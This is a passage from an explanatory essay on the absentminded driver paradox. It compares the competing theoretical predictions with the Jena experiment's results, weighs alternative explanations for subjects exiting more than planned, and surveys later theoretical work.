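How much more often he exits depends on where s comes from. If he assumes that he has been following the best plan, then s is p*/2, and his best choice is also p*/2. But if he always chose this way, he would reach the second intersection less often than he had assumed. If his belief has to fit his new choice, then s is p/2, and solving p = p* − p/2 gives 2p*/3. Tree 5 pays 30, 90 and 40, so p* is 60/100, or 0.60. The driver who reconsiders will continue with probability 0.30 if his belief fits the plan and 0.40 if it fits his new choice. With the original payoffs, the same formulas give 1/3 and 4/9, the values in the 1997 dispute.

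### Predicted and actual levels

On tree 5, subjects with induced absentmindedness came very close to 0.40. The other trees and treatments fit less well:

| | Tree 1 | Tree 5 | Tree 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan, p* | 75% | 60% | 25% |
| Reconsidering, belief fits the plan (p*/2) | 37.5% | 30% | 12.5% |
| Reconsidering, belief fits the new choice (2p*/3) | 50% | 40% | 16.7% |
| Actual, induced with guesses | 42.3% | 39.9% | 27.6% |
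| Actual, induced without guesses | 49.7% | 43.5% | 30.8% |
| Actual, imposed with guesses | 56.4% | 51.3% | 30.5% |
| Actual, imposed without guesses | 58.4% | 51.0% | 30.0% |

On tree 10, subjects continued more often than either version of the analysis predicts, and even more often than the best plan prescribes. Over all ten paradox trees, the averages under induced absentmindedness differed from 2p*/3 by about 4 points with guesses and 6 without, and from p* by 17 and 13. Under imposed absentmindedness, the averages were closer to p*, differing from it by 7 or 8 points and from 2p*/3 by 12 or 13.

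Subjects' plans also differed from p*, so it may be fairer to compare how much the probability of continuing fell from plan to action. A driver who goes from p* to 2p*/3 lowers this probability by 25 percentage points on tree 1 but only 8 on tree 10. Under induced absentmindedness with guesses, subjects did lower it more on tree 1 (21 points) than on tree 10 (13 points). Without guesses, it fell by about 14 points on both. Under imposed absentmindedness, it fell more on tree 10 than on tree 1, the reverse of the prediction.

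Assuming that subjects started from their own plans does not explain their choices either. Those with induced absentmindedness and no guesses planned to continue on tree 10 with an average probability of 45%. A driver who reconsidered that plan would set s at about 0.23 and continue with a probability of only about 2%, but the subjects continued with a probability of 31%. Piccione and Rubinstein's analysis therefore predicts the direction correctly everywhere, but it predicts the levels well only under induced absentmindedness, and mostly on the trees with a higher p*.

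### What the other theory permits

Aumann and colleagues allow the driver to choose only at the intersection where he is. Suppose he expects to continue with probability q in his other choice for the same map. Under the Jena rules, continuing now is worth more to him than exiting now by

(b−c)(p*−q).

If q equals p*, the difference is zero and, as Schwarz objected, the driver does no better by keeping to the plan than by departing from it. But this does not justify a regular shift towards exiting. A driver who knew that he tended to exit more on the road than he had planned would expect q to be below p*, so he would do best to continue for certain.

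Many subjects had not planned to use p*. On tree 1, p* was 75%, but subjects planned on average to continue 61–64% of the time. If a subject assumes he will follow such a plan at his other choice, continuing now is worth between 2 and 3 units more than exiting. Yet subjects exited more often than they had planned. They would have had an even stronger reason to continue if they had correctly foreseen how they would make their other choice on the road.

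On tree 10, the average plan was 37–45%, above the best plan (p*) of 25%. Exiting is then the better reply to the plan, so more exiting fits both Aumann and colleagues' reasoning and Piccione and Rubinstein's. The same holds on tree 3 and trees 6 to 9, where the average plan was also above p* in every treatment. On tree 5, the average plan was close to p*.

The two ways of reasoning clearly conflict only on trees 1, 2 and 4, where the average plan was below p* in every treatment. These trees provide 12 of the 40 comparisons, and the probability of continuing fell in all 12. All six falls under induced absentmindedness were significant, but only two of the six under imposed absentmindedness were significant at the 5% level. These figures are also averages, and a subject who had planned to continue on tree 1 with a probability of 90% had a reason to exit more.

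Aumann and colleagues make a claim about what a rational driver should choose, so no pattern of actual choices could refute it. But the results are evidence that people do not ordinarily reason in the way Aumann and colleagues recommend.

### Other explanations

All subjects planned before they drove, so practice or tiredness could have changed their choices. Practice should have brought them closer to the best plan. Under induced absentmindedness without guesses, they did move closer to it on tree 10, from 45% to 31%, but further from it on tree 1, from 64% to 50%.

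The control trees show little sign that tired subjects drifted towards exiting on every map. On trees 13 and 14, where subjects should always continue, the probability of continuing fell by two points or less, and on trees 11 and 12, where they should always exit, it rose. This evidence is not decisive, because a habit of exiting might show only where the right choice is unclear. Levati and colleagues would have needed a group that drove first in order to rule out an effect of order.

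A drift towards 50%, as happens when people stop paying attention, would not explain the choices on trees 7 to 10, although it would fit those on the control trees and the paradox trees with a high p*. On trees 7 to 10, all 16 average plans were already below 50%, and all 16 fell further by a statistically significant amount.

Under induced absentmindedness, subjects could also use elapsed time as a clue, but this alone would not lower the average on every tree. A subject who always continued in the first half of the session and always exited in the second would continue in about half of his choices, as would a subject who always knew where he was. Using elapsed time or memory sensibly should therefore have raised the average on trees 7 to 10.

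Poor use of the clock is harder to rule out. Subjects with induced absentmindedness seem to have guessed "second" more than half the time, perhaps because they had already seen every map while planning. A driver who overestimates his chance of being at the second intersection will exit too often under either theory. This could explain part of the larger gap under induced absentmindedness, but it is less likely to explain the gap under imposed absentmindedness, where neither the clock nor familiarity with a map could help.

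Finally, mistakes were cheap. A driver who continues with probability p at both intersections, instead of p*, loses on average

(b−c)(p−p*)².

On tree 5, continuing with probability 0.40 instead of the best probability, 0.60, costs 50 × 0.04 = 2 units, or 1.4 cents. A subject who continued with two-thirds of the best probability on all 40 paradox maps would have lost about 37 cents in total, compared with average earnings of over €35. The low stakes may explain why subjects did not think harder, but not why they erred towards exiting, because a mistake of a given size costs the same above p* as below it.

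### Acting as though they knew

Levati and colleagues point to several patterns in the choices that neither theory explains. To account for them, they conjecture that absentminded people are influenced by what they would do if they were not absentminded, and so behave partly as though they knew which intersection they were at.

A driver who knew he was at the second intersection would exit on every paradox tree, continue on tree 11 and keep to the best plan on trees 12 to 14. If subjects sometimes acted as though they were at the second intersection, they should exit more on the paradox trees, continue more on tree 11 and hardly change on trees 12 to 14. Their choices followed this pattern. The conjecture also fits how subjects drove after making a guess, even under imposed absentmindedness.

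The averages allow a rough check. If a subject acts as though he were at the second intersection in a fraction w of his choices, and otherwise follows his plan, his probability of continuing on a paradox tree falls to 1 − w times its planned level. The actual averages were 69.0% of the planned level under induced absentmindedness and 85.1% under imposed, so w would be about 31% and 15%, or 23% overall. On tree 11, continuing rose from 2% to 23% across all treatments, which gives a w of about 21%. A similar w therefore accounts for both the extra exiting on the paradox trees and the extra continuing on tree 11. Piccione and Rubinstein's way of reconsidering could also produce a fall of about a third on the paradox trees, but on tree 11 it gives a driver who planned to exit no reason to continue. Tree 11 is therefore important evidence for the conjecture, but it is only one tree.

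The conjecture does not explain why the thought of being at the second intersection should sway subjects more than the thought of being at the first. If both thoughts had swayed them equally, subjects would have moved towards 50% and continued more on trees 7 to 10. The conjecture also implies that subjects who guessed "first" would continue more than planned. Those with induced absentmindedness did so on nine of the ten paradox trees, but those with imposed absentmindedness exited more than planned on trees 6 to 10.

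A taste for risk is another possible explanation, because a subject who bets on being at the second intersection and also drives as though he were there does well if he is right and badly if he is wrong. Levati and colleagues mention this explanation but find it implausible.

In the abstract of their 2010 working paper, Levati and colleagues wrote that their behavioral principle "best explains the data". The abstract of the 2014 article does not mention the principle, and in the conclusion they call for further studies to test it and to work out how it relates to Piccione and Rubinstein's analysis. The later, more cautious wording seems right, because the main evidence for the principle is the same set of choices it was meant to explain.

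### Later work

As of late 2026, there appears to be no published replication of the Jena experiment and no later laboratory test of the absentminded driver. Theorists have continued to write about the problem, and one later solution might at first seem to explain the extra exiting.

Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, argue that the driver does learn something when he sees an intersection. They divide the journey into two moments. If he takes the first exit, then at the second moment he is already on his way to the disastrous area. Seeing an intersection rules this out, so he should update his beliefs. With the original payoffs, his expected payoff then becomes

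(8p − 6p²) / (1+p),

which is highest at √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. Schwarz had reached the same figure by another route. Milano and Perea conclude that a driver who decides on the road should continue less often than he planned, and that he is not being inconsistent, since his information has changed.

They support this with an argument about betting. A bookmaker offers the driver one bet before the journey and another at every intersection he reaches, both on whether he will avoid the disastrous area. If he avoids it, he passes two intersections and makes the second bet twice. Milano and Perea prove that unless his odds on avoiding it double when he sees an intersection, the bookmaker can design bets that he will accept but that are certain to lose him money overall.

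The betting argument supports the belief well, but it does not determine what the driver should choose, because in it he controls only the bet in front of him. Milano and Perea get 0.53 by having the driver choose one value of p for both intersections, a step that Aumann and colleagues reject.

The argument does not apply to the Jena experiment. Subjects there made a second choice for every map even if they had already exited, so being asked to choose did not tell them that they had continued. If a subject's beliefs change with his choice as Milano and Perea propose, his expected payoff at the action stage is the same as at the planning stage, and p* is still best. Their solution therefore cannot explain why subjects exited more, but the extra exiting does not count against it. An experimenter could test it by asking for a second choice only from subjects who had continued at the first intersection.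 Milano and Perea do not cite the experiment.

In *Bargaining with Absentmindedness*, Wittbrodt (2026) applies Aumann and colleagues' approach to a negotiation with a fixed number of rounds, in which one side makes all the offers and the other cannot tell which round it is. Someone who does not know that the final round has come may reasonably hold out for a better offer, and the other side may give in to avoid losing the deal. Wittbrodt assumes that the absentminded bargainer takes his own answers in other rounds as fixed, and shows that he then behaves like someone who committed to a single rule before the talks began.

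The Jena subjects did not behave as if they were committed to their plans. Levati and colleagues' conjecture suggests that bargainers may sometimes act as if they knew they were in the final round. If they do, they will accept poor offers more readily than Wittbrodt's model implies. Wittbrodt notes that few papers study absentmindedness in economic games, and cites no laboratory test of it.
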